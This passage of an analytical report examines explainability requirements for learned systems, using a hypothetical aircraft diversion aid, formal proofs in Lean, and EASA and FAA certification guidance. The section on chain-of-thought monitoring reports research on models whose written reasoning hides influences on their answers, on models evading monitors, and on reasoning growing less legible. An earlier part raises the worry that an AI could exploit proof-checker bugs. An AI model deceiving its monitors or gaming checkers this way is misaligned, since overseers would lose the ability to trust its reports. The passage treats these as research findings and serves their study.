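Other authors doubt that a universal definition can exist. Winfield and colleagues write that arguably no definition of an ethical value will ever be universally accepted, so they aimed for one that works within a single standard. Rudin, as Graziani and colleagues summarize her view, considers interpretability too dependent on the subject area for a general-purpose definition. A points table for airports and a readable model of pneumonia risk may have little in common except that the relevant experts can understand them.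 Nannini and colleagues want precise definitions, but also policies flexible enough to change as research advances.

These objections are stronger against a single fixed meaning than against a shared template for definitions. Leue and colleagues cite a suggestion by Langer and colleagues for a definition with parameters, which works like a template with blanks. Each body could keep its own word and state who should understand what, in what situation and for what purpose. For the diversion aid, one entry might be "why this airport came first, for the crew, in flight, to decide whether to accept it". Another might be "how the network ranks airports in fog, for the certifier, before approval, to find unsafe behaviour". NIST's definition of explainability would leave the audience blank, so an applicant would know to ask who the audience is before building anything.

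## Whether a system can show its reasoning without people understanding it

"The system shows its reasoning" can mean that a record of the reasoning is available, that the record is faithful, or that a given audience understands it. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

### Weights, logs and messages

If the supplier of the diversion network publishes every weight, the record is available. It is also faithful, provided the published weights match the installed ones, because those weights produce the rankings. But nobody can understand a hundred thousand weights by reading them.

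A complete log of one ranking would list the inputs and every activation, which is the number that a unit in the network passes on. An engineer could use the log and the weights to redo the arithmetic by hand and confirm that every step was correct. At ten seconds for each of about 100,000 multiplications, this would take her almost 12 days without a break. But to find out what the network would recommend in a lighter wind, she would have to do all the arithmetic again.

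The crosswind message, by contrast, is available and the crew understand it, but it isn't faithful, because the network in that example ranked the airports by runway length.

A decision tree with three levels of questions about runway, wind and fuel can meet all three conditions. If the supplier later withdraws the document, the engineers who studied the tree still understand the system, but a new assessor has nothing to inspect.

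| Case | Record available to the certifier | Record faithful | Engineers understand the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complete log of activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crosswind message | Yes | No | They understand the message, but not the network's reasoning |
| Small decision tree, disclosed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small decision tree, later withdrawn | No | Yes, but only the supplier has it | Yes, if they studied it earlier |

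### NIST separates what ISO/IEC combine

Whether the log counts as an explanation depends on the definition. NIST (2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI in a report numbered NISTIR 8312:

- **Explanation:** the system delivers "accompanying evidence or reasons for outcomes and processes".
- **Meaningful:** its explanations are "understandable to individual users".
- **Explanation accuracy:** its explanations "correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output".
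- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Some summaries say that a system must give reasons "for all outputs", but that wording comes from a 2020 draft.

Because the first three principles are separate, an explanation can be accurate without being meaningful. The activation log is an example, if it counts as evidence for the ranking. The crosswind message is meaningful to the crew but inaccurate. The fourth principle covers when the system should answer. For example, the diversion aid might withhold its ranking when the weather reports are missing.

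ISO/IEC's 2025 definition requires comprehension, so the log is not an explanation, and a system that offers only the log is not explainable. NIST and ISO/IEC could disagree about whether the system had provided an explanation even if they agreed on every fact about the log.

### A proof that computers have checked and people cannot yet follow

A log of activations is a weak example of reasoning that nobody understands, because it proves very little. Mathematics now has a much stronger example in the formal proof. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Software normally does the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

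On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from those at the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. The proof is about 17 million lines long.

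The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the vetted statement. Several independent programs had checked the proof itself. One of them accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

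People have made much slower progress. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at over 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke. Landymore gives the real figure as 60,000 pages.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his attempt at a readable guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses stated in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright.

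On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same theorems, and six checking programs accepted it. Sernau's group also posted an edition of about 300,000 lines, which they call the readable one, so the shortest version is not necessarily the easiest to understand.

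The Lean code shows why the theorem is true but doesn't record what happened inside Claude during the search. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the code is a justification but not necessarily a rationale. This doesn't matter for a proof, because the validity of its steps doesn't depend on how someone found them.

### The argument for doing without understanding

If a computer can certify such a proof, perhaps a certifier could accept a learned system in the same way. The argument has four premises:

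1. The certifier needs to know that a claim is true, but not why it is true.
2. The record contains every step from accepted assumptions to the claim.
3. A program can check each step by fixed rules, without anyone understanding the whole.
4. The program accepts only valid steps.

It follows that if the program accepts the record, the certifier can rely on the claim even though nobody understands the record.

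The Lean proof satisfies the second and third premises. It starts from three standard axioms, and Rubinstein reports that an independently written checker found no errors in almost 1.5 million declarations, such as definitions and theorems.

The fourth premise has needed more work. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen a system do this without being explicitly asked to.

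He responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes that standard set theory is sound. People still have to trust a few checkers and axioms, but these are far easier to examine than 17 million lines.

The first premise is the most controversial. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the institute's prize problems. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and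 it must gain broad acceptance.

People can come to understand a system's reasoning after the system has shown it. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) reported that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

These objections concern the purpose of mathematics, so they don't show that a certifier needs understanding too. Mathematicians want ideas they can use elsewhere, while a certifier mainly wants to know that the aid won't send an aircraft to a dangerous runway. If a proof shows this for the installed network, the certifier can rely on it without learning anything from it.

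But a certifier's work continues after approval. If engineers retrain the network, a proof about the old weights no longer applies. A program can try to prove the claim again, but if it fails, someone has to work out what changed. An accident investigator also needs to know why the network recommended a particular airport. The first premise is therefore reasonable for approving a frozen network, but weaker for maintaining or investigating one.

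### People still have to read the claim

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the claim in the proof is the one the certifier cares about. No checker can establish this, because it depends on what people meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because it applies to all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

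A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could believe a computer had confirmed the main result.

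Even reading a theorem's statement can be a lot of work. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is short and is part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have changed it to fit what they had proved. A certifier does not have this protection when the applicant writes both the specification and the proof.

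"Recommend a suitable airport" cannot be stated exactly. Whether an airport is suitable may depend on the weather, the fuel, a sick passenger and how tired the crew are, and experienced pilots can disagree. The applicant could define "suitable" as "ranked first by the network", but the proof would then be trivial and worthless. Defining it as "the airport that most experienced pilots would choose" is closer to what people mean, but engineers can only estimate that from a sample of pilots, not prove it from the network's weights.

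The activation log has a similar limitation. A program can check every multiplication in it, but this shows only that these inputs produced this ranking, not that the ranking is any good.

### Proving part of what is wanted

The applicant can reply that some requirements are exact, even if "suitable" isn't. A partial specification states one such requirement, and in formal verification a program tries to prove that the network meets it for every input in a given range.

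A toy network with two units is enough to show how it works. Let *m* be the length of the runway minus the landing distance, in kilometres, so *m* is negative if the runway is too short. Let *v* be the visibility, from 0 in thick fog to 1 in clear air. The network computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\;m+0.2v)$$

$$h_2=\max(0,\;v-m)$$

$$\text{score}=0.3+2h_1-0.5h_2$$

Suppose the display shows only airports that score at least 0.6. An airport whose runway is up to a kilometre too short must never reach that score, whatever the visibility.

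To prove this, a program can calculate the range of each quantity. When *m* lies between −1 and 0 and *v* between 0 and 1, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and *h*₂ lies between 0 and 2. The score is highest when *h*₁ is large and *h*₂ is small, so it cannot exceed 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.7. This bound is above 0.6, so it does not yet prove the claim.

The bound is too pessimistic because it combines values that cannot occur together. *h*₁ reaches 0.2 only in clear air, when *h*₂ is 1 or more. The program can therefore divide the problem in two:

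| Visibility | Largest possible *h*₁ | Smallest possible *h*₂ | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.45 |

Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof. It covers infinitely many combinations of runway and visibility, which no amount of testing could do, and it doesn't require anyone to understand why the network has these weights.

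In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a more sophisticated method to verify properties of much larger networks. They studied a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which has 45 networks of 300 units each. Each unit can be active or inactive, so a single network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the program has to rule out most of them without examining them separately.

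One property required that the network not advise that the aircraft is clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards it, within a specified range of distances and speeds. The program proved that this property held for all 42 networks the researchers checked. It also found an input that violated another property, which gives engineers a specific fault to investigate.

However, an ordinary filter could enforce an exact rule like the one about short runways, and proving that the network follows the rule would then add little. The judgements that nobody could write down are the hardest to specify.

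Comparative properties are a better answer to this objection. A specification could require monotonicity, so that a longer runway never lowers an airport's score. This constrains the network even when nobody can say which airport is right. Monotonicity is easy to prove for the toy network because a larger *m* can only raise *h*₁ and lower *h*₂, and the score adds *h*₁ and subtracts *h*₂. A simple filter could not enforce this rule, because the rule compares the network's scores for different inputs.

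Proving such properties can rule out many kinds of bad behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the recommendations are suitable. For example, a network that gave every airport the same score would satisfy the comparative rule. Formal verification also takes the inputs as given, so it cannot detect an out-of-date runway database. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding by the onboard computer.

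### The reasoning that language models write down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is usually in ordinary language, so people seem able to understand it, unlike the activation log. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) recommend monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile.

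A Lean kernel cannot check a chain of thought about which airport is best. The text therefore has to be legible for people to use it at all, and they can only use it to predict what the model will do if it is also faithful.

A model's explanation of its own calculation can be fluent and mathematically correct but fail to describe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

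*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often written reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

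The unfaithful reasoning was long and detailed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it averaged about 2,060 tokens (pieces of text), compared with about 1,440 for faithful reasoning. A certifier who took detail as a sign of honesty would therefore have been misled.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, by asking models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. They measured the rate of such rationalization at 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning turned on.

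The different results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because the two tests measured different things. The hint experiment counted only cases in which a known influence had changed the answer. The paired questions detected only contradictions, so a model that reasons unfaithfully but consistently would pass that test. Neither percentage is a general rate of faithfulness, and both come from models that are well over a year old.

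The hint experiment may also be an unusually harsh test of written reasoning, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made harmful tasks difficult enough that models had to write out their reasoning to complete them. The models could then hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

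That protection weakens as models need to write out less of their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider decline in the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. For such problems, the written record may be missing, or the model may not have needed it.

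People may not be able to read a model's written reasoning even when the model needs it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 reasoning models. Except for the Claude models, they often wrote reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave a readable answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped models answer correctly. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when models answered the same questions repeatedly, their more legible attempts were no more or less accurate than the others, so the role of the illegible text remains unclear. If it does help, then like the activation log, it is available and reflects part of the real process, but its readers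 cannot follow it.

If a language model ranked the airports and wrote out its reasons, engineers could adapt the hint experiment by changing only the wind. If the ranking changed, the written reasons should mention the wind. This test would reveal influences that the model left out, but not reasons that it invented. To find invented reasons, the engineers would have to test each reason the model gave, as they did with the crosswind message.

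## What aviation certifiers demand

EASA asks applicants to explain a learned system as well as test it. The FAA asks mainly for measurements of the trained model and treats explainability as a subject for research. An applicant who wants both agencies to approve the diversion aid would therefore need some evidence that only EASA has asked for.

### Two kinds of explainability at EASA

EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. The crosswind message fits this definition badly because, although it is understandable and useful, it does not describe how the network produced its ranking. On this point, EASA's definition is closer to ISO/IEC's 2022 definition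 than to the 2025 one, which allows a reason the system never used.

EASA divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want details of the system's inner workings to find bias, establish where the model stops working or reconstruct an accident. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need information that helps with their current task.

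The paper sets objectives for applicants. EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover development and post-operations explainability, and EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover operational explainability. EASA suggests means of compliance for many of them and calls these means "anticipated" because formal rules and guidance have yet to follow. It also concedes that current technology may not meet some objectives.

### Learning assurance comes first

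EASA makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, because an explanation is of little use without confidence in the network's performance. Learning assurance is a set of planned, systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that the applicant has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, work on data it has not seen (generalization) and tolerate disturbances (robustness).

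For the diversion aid, this work would begin with the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the network has to work. The applicant might specify runways between 1,500 and 4,500 metres long, visibility down to 200 metres and airports no higher than 3,000 metres. The training data would have to represent that whole range and be correctly labelled. After training, engineers would test the network on separate data, then show that moving it to the aircraft's computer had not degraded its behaviour.

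Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one objective calls for quantified bounds on generalization. The simplest bound comes from testing the network on new data. If it never recommends too short a runway in 3,000 independent cases, engineers can solve $(1-p)^{3000}=0.05$ for *p*, the error rate at which that result would have a 5% chance. The answer is about 0.1%, so they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher.

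This bound applies only to flights like those in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 cases were in fog, the same calculation for fog gives a bound of almost 10%. An explanation cannot replace the missing data, although it might help engineers notice the gap.

EASA also limits how critical the network may be. For now, it will accept supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only at level C or below. If the safety assessment puts the diversion aid at level B, it can't be approved under this guidance, however well its outputs are explained.

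### What engineers and investigators would receive

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations, along with their roles and expected expertise. EASA expects the list to include at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. EXP-02 requires the applicant to describe what each group needs. For the diversion network, this should cover how the inputs relate to the ranking, whether any bias remains (such as a preference for busy airports), and whether the network has unintended behaviours.

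EXP-03 requires the applicant to document the methods that meet those needs, and a SHAP chart would go in this documentation. EASA gives little guidance on choosing a method. It offers examples, such as saliency maps, only for networks that process images, and calls them illustrative. EASA also sets no minimum for faithfulness. Because the applicant also describes the needs, it can describe modest ones that are easy to meet, unless the certifier objects.

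EASA's terms may cause confusion because they differ from ISO/IEC's. EASA calls a local explanation "post hoc" and a global one "a priori". For example, EASA would class a chart of the inputs that matter most across all flights as a priori, while ISO/IEC would class it as post hoc because it comes from analysing a trained network.

EXP-04 to EXP-07 concern monitoring in flight. The aid must be able to provide a level of confidence in its output and check that its inputs are inside the ODD, its outputs are within the specified performance limits and its confidence is high enough. The input check covers both range and distribution. An airport at 4,000 metres would fail on range. Thick fog in a gale could fail on distribution even if the visibility and wind were each within their limits.

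Under EXP-08 and EXP-09, the applicant must provide a way to record the results of these checks, the sequence of inputs and outputs, and the crew's interactions with the aid. The airline would use the recordings to monitor safety, and the applicant would use them to detect drift, such as a winter with far more fog than in the training data. Accident investigators need them too, so an airborne system requires memory that survives a crash. Since the diversion network's weights are frozen, investigators could reproduce the ranking by feeding the recorded inputs into an identical copy, but they would still have to work out why the network produced it.

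Monitoring and recording do not show how the network ranks airports. A display could read "confidence 62%" whether a network or a points table produced the ranking. EASA's definition of explainability does not cover such a figure, although EASA suggests including it in explanations where needed. NIST similarly includes knowledge limits in its principles of explainable AI. Grouping these features under explainability makes sense if the aim is to help people decide when to rely on a system, but an applicant could then meet six of the nine objectives without explaining any ranking.

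### What the crew would receive

EASA's examples of Level 1B systems, which help people make decisions, include an assistant that provides the best diversion option. The crew still makes the decision. For each relevant output, the applicant works out what explanation the crew needs (EXP-10) and ensures that the assistant presents it clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). The crew must be able to use the explanation to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate (EXP-12).

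EASA suggests that an explanation might cover the system's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the context it considered, its data sources and any trade-offs. The trade-offs could be especially important for the diversion aid. If the network learned from one airline's past diversions, it may favour airports where that airline has mechanics and spare aircraft, which a crew with a sick passenger would want to know. The data sources matter because two pilots may otherwise be relying on different weather reports.

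EXP-13 and EXP-14 concern how much detail explanations should give. EASA recommends concise explanations when time is short, and adds that users who trust the system may accept fewer details. However, users' willingness to accept less detail is a poor guide to how much they need, because crews that trust a flawed network too much need the detail most.

EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover the timing of explanations. EASA writes that a user in a time-critical situation gains nothing from a real-time explanation, so it can come afterwards. That suits a system that acts automatically, but an explanation from the diversion aid cannot help the crew choose an airport if it arrives after they have chosen. If they have no time to read a reason, they must either accept the recommendation on trust or check the airport themselves.

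EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. This objective ought to exclude the crosswind message, but EASA lists no anticipated means of compliance for it. If a valid explanation only has to be true and relevant, the crosswind message passes. If it has to be faithful, the applicant needs tests like the earlier one with altered wind and runway figures. A certifier could settle what "valid" means for one project by agreeing on the tests in advance.

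EXP-18 and EXP-19 require procedures and training for the monitoring alerts, and timely warnings of unsafe operating conditions. EASA also treats training as "latent explainability", because pilots who have learned how the system works can infer the reasons for its output in flight. An applicant could therefore count a training course towards explainability with EASA, but not under TS 6254.

### How the demand changes with automation

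The explanation that end users need depends on how much the system does by itself.

| EASA level | Example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Display that makes nearby traffic easier to see | Nothing beyond existing rules for cockpit design |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | Diversion assistant | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough for the user to work with the system towards the user's goal |
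| 2B: collaboration | Virtual co-pilot alongside a single human pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a shared plan |
| 3A: supervised automation | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B: full automation | Flight with no human involvement | None, because there is no end user |

The result for Level 3B follows from the definition, because operational explainability serves an end user and Level 3B has none. But a crew that reads explanations can also catch the system's mistakes, and full automation removes that check. An air traffic controller, who is not an end user of the system, might still want to know why a pilotless aircraft was diverting.

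Engineers, certifiers and investigators still need explanations at Level 3B. EASA expects development and post-operations explainability to be needed at Levels 1 to 3, with the amount depending mainly on how critical the system is. Full automation may be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

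EASA also anticipates that some networks will remain opaque. If an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for explainability and learning assurance, a separate layer of protection may cover the remaining risk, though it cannot make up for a missing safety assessment. For example, a monitor could switch the network off when it produces a bad output and hand over to a conventional backup. EASA considers such protection more likely to be necessary at higher levels of automation and criticality.

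### What the FAA asks for instead

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that "such explanations are not readily extendable to AI". It doesn't ask for a new kind of explanation in response, and it mentions explainability only in a list of research topics.

The FAA instead suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft. It also lists a possible industry standard for validating some learned algorithms as black boxes, which the pilots' body ECA considers unsuitable for aircraft. The FAA is also studying runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a secondary system if the learned one misbehaves. It asks why the secondary system isn't the primary one if it can guarantee safe performance,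 a question that also applies to EASA's safety net.

The FAA is exploring, with NASA and industry, a framework for assurance cases that depends on three properties. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people want, and correctness means that the implementation has that behaviour. Innocuity means that anything else in the implementation has no unacceptable effect. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. For the diversion network, it would require evidence that the weights don't produce harmful behaviour that nobody specified.

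The two agencies also differ on how people should think about AI in the cockpit. EASA lists building users' trust among the purposes of explanation, and its Level 2B example is a virtual co-pilot. The FAA deliberately avoids writing about trust in AI. It states that AI cannot be a copilot and that pilots must understand they cannot reason or negotiate with it. The FAA is concerned that human-like language obscures the designer's responsibility and leads pilots to expect AI to malfunction as a human would.

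The FAA still wants pilots to understand the modes, operation and malfunctions of their automation, but it treats this as a human factors issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that FAA certification will also require AI decisions to be traceable to requirements and open to human understanding or oversight. The FAA's roadmap does not state that requirement, and it describes the links between requirements and a learned implementation as broken.

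In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for the diversion network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Share of test cases in which the top airport is the labelled one |
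| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Rankings in fog, and rankings at airports above the altitude limit |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error in use | Estimated rate of wrong recommendations on new flights |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good an output is | How often recommendations with 90% confidence are right |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes | Change in score when the crosswind rises by one knot |
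| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Number of past diversions in fog, at night and to short runways |

Under this definition of behaviour, a preference for busy airports in fog counts as intended if the ODD includes fog. The applicant would have to detect this fault through poor precision or a high expected error, which requires test data with enough foggy cases.

Measuring sensitivity can reveal unexpected behaviour in a network. The two-unit toy network computes a score from spare runway length and visibility. With 0.3 kilometres to spare and a visibility of 0.8, the score is 0.97. Another 100 metres of runway raises it to 1.22, but improving the visibility to 0.9 lowers it to 0.96. An engineer would want to know why better visibility lowers the score.

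The simplest saliency method measures how sensitive a model's output is to each pixel of an image. An applicant could therefore submit the same calculation to the FAA as a measure of sensitivity and to EASA, under EXP-03, as a local explanation.

### The Collins cruise-level network

The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace took part in an early trial of the FAA's approach. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network to suggest an altitude to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-risk function, at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

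Collins submitted a white paper covering the network's design, intended use, operational design domain (ODD), training data and training process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, mention neither an explanation method nor explanations for the pilot in their account of this evidence. They add that the network had to undergo the usual assurance in full, even though it was only one component of a larger system.

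The result was an approved issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle unusual certification questions on individual projects. It records an agreed means of compliance for the network under several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. An agreement on how to show compliance is not yet approval of a product, so Bezzecchi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they take the project as a demonstration that existing processes can certify machine learning.

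The case is also easier than the diversion aid because Collins has an algorithm to compare the network with, so engineers can run both on the same flight and treat any large difference as an error. EASA classes such networks as surrogate models, which approximate a slower but more accurate model. It adds two objectives for them, which require the applicant to establish how accurate the reference model is and to deal with the extra uncertainty from approximating it.

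The diversion aid has no reference algorithm, and experienced pilots may disagree about the best airport. An applicant could submit the same three kinds of evidence for it, but the test results would be less conclusive. At Level D, Collins also did not have to meet the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage that a learned system cannot meaningfully satisfy. The cruise-level function would probably be Level 1B under EASA's scheme, in which case the pilot would also need an explanation of the suggested altitude.

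### Proposals since 2024

Operational explainability is also part of NPA 2025-07, the rules EASA proposed in November 2025. EASA told Halldale that it is a key element in ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. The framework would still initially limit how critical an AI system may be and prohibit safety-related systems from learning in service.

EASA (2026) used different wording in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Under the heading "Transparency and explainability", it asks for the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This summary is not a formal definition, but it omits the 2024 requirement to describe how the system produces its results. A good data sheet could supply most of this information, and ISO/IEC would call that transparency.

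A second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. For this rulemaking task, EASA lists regulations that include those on aircrew and on air traffic controller licensing, so the work could affect training as well as equipment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the second proposal was due in 2026. EASA did not list it among the recent deliverables in its September paper.

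EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance, the Concept Paper, in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It covers Level 3 systems, including those whose end user is absent, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic or knowledge. The September paper adds a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with an end user or a link to a decision.

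ED-324, the industry standard for developing airborne machine learning, may become a means of compliance that both agencies accept. SAE International's US version, ARP6983, has the same text. The committee's presentation of the seventh draft, *SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 (2025)*, set a June 2026 publication target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development.

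The draft covers supervised learning up to level C, if the model stops learning before it enters service. Applicants would have to set requirements for the learned component, manage the data, design and verify the model, and show that it keeps its performance after installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. EASA worried mainly that the standard would come too late for its rules.

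Explainability has little role in this plan. The committee listed it as a concern in an earlier document, but explains how the draft protects safety in terms of performance, data quality and controlled development. The first edition excludes human factors, so it will not cover what the crew sees. EUROCAE planned a separate report on human factors for the end of 2026 and the standard's supporting information for mid-2027.

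### Which demands depend on the word

Much of what EASA calls explainability appears in the FAA's approach under another heading.

| What the applicant must provide | EASA's heading | Nearest FAA heading |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the output | Explainability | Characteristic of the model |
| Records from service | Explainability | Continued operational safety |
| Crew knowledge of limits and malfunctions | Explainability and other human factors | Human factors |
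| Good performance on new data | Learning assurance | Precision and expected error |
| An account of how the network ranks airports | Explainability | Research topic, though sensitivity covers part of it |
| The reason for one recommendation | Explainability | No requirement specific to AI |

The case for confidence levels, ODD monitoring, recording and warnings would be just as strong if EASA dropped the word "explainability". An airline needs to know when the diversion aid has left its ODD, whether or not anyone understands the network. Some of the display requirements would also remain, because EASA's existing cockpit design rules are meant to produce displays that crews can use without error.

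There would be no basis for demanding that engineers receive an account of how the network works (EXP-01 to EXP-03), or that the crew's explanation cover how the aid produced its recommendation. Cockpit design rules could require the crosswind message to be legible, timely and true, but they would give a certifier little reason to ask whether the crosswind had influenced the ranking. EASA also offers the least help with these two demands, so an applicant could finish the rest of the work without knowing how to satisfy them.

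## What certifiers demand in medicine, road vehicles and machinery

Outside aviation, assessors have less basis for asking that a learned system be explained, because many of the relevant texts are voluntary and the binding ones often avoid the word "explainability". To compare these texts, suppose a neural network reads chest scans and flags those that may show lung cancer. In trials it catches 94 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 8 of every 100 healthy patients. It does better than the radiologists in the same trials, but nobody can explain why it flags a particular scan.

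Some people would approve this network on its trial results, as regulators approve drugs whose mechanism is only partly known. Others object that a trial covers only certain hospitals, and that the network may have learned something that holds only there, as the pneumonia detector did when it relied on hospitals' markers.

### Medical devices

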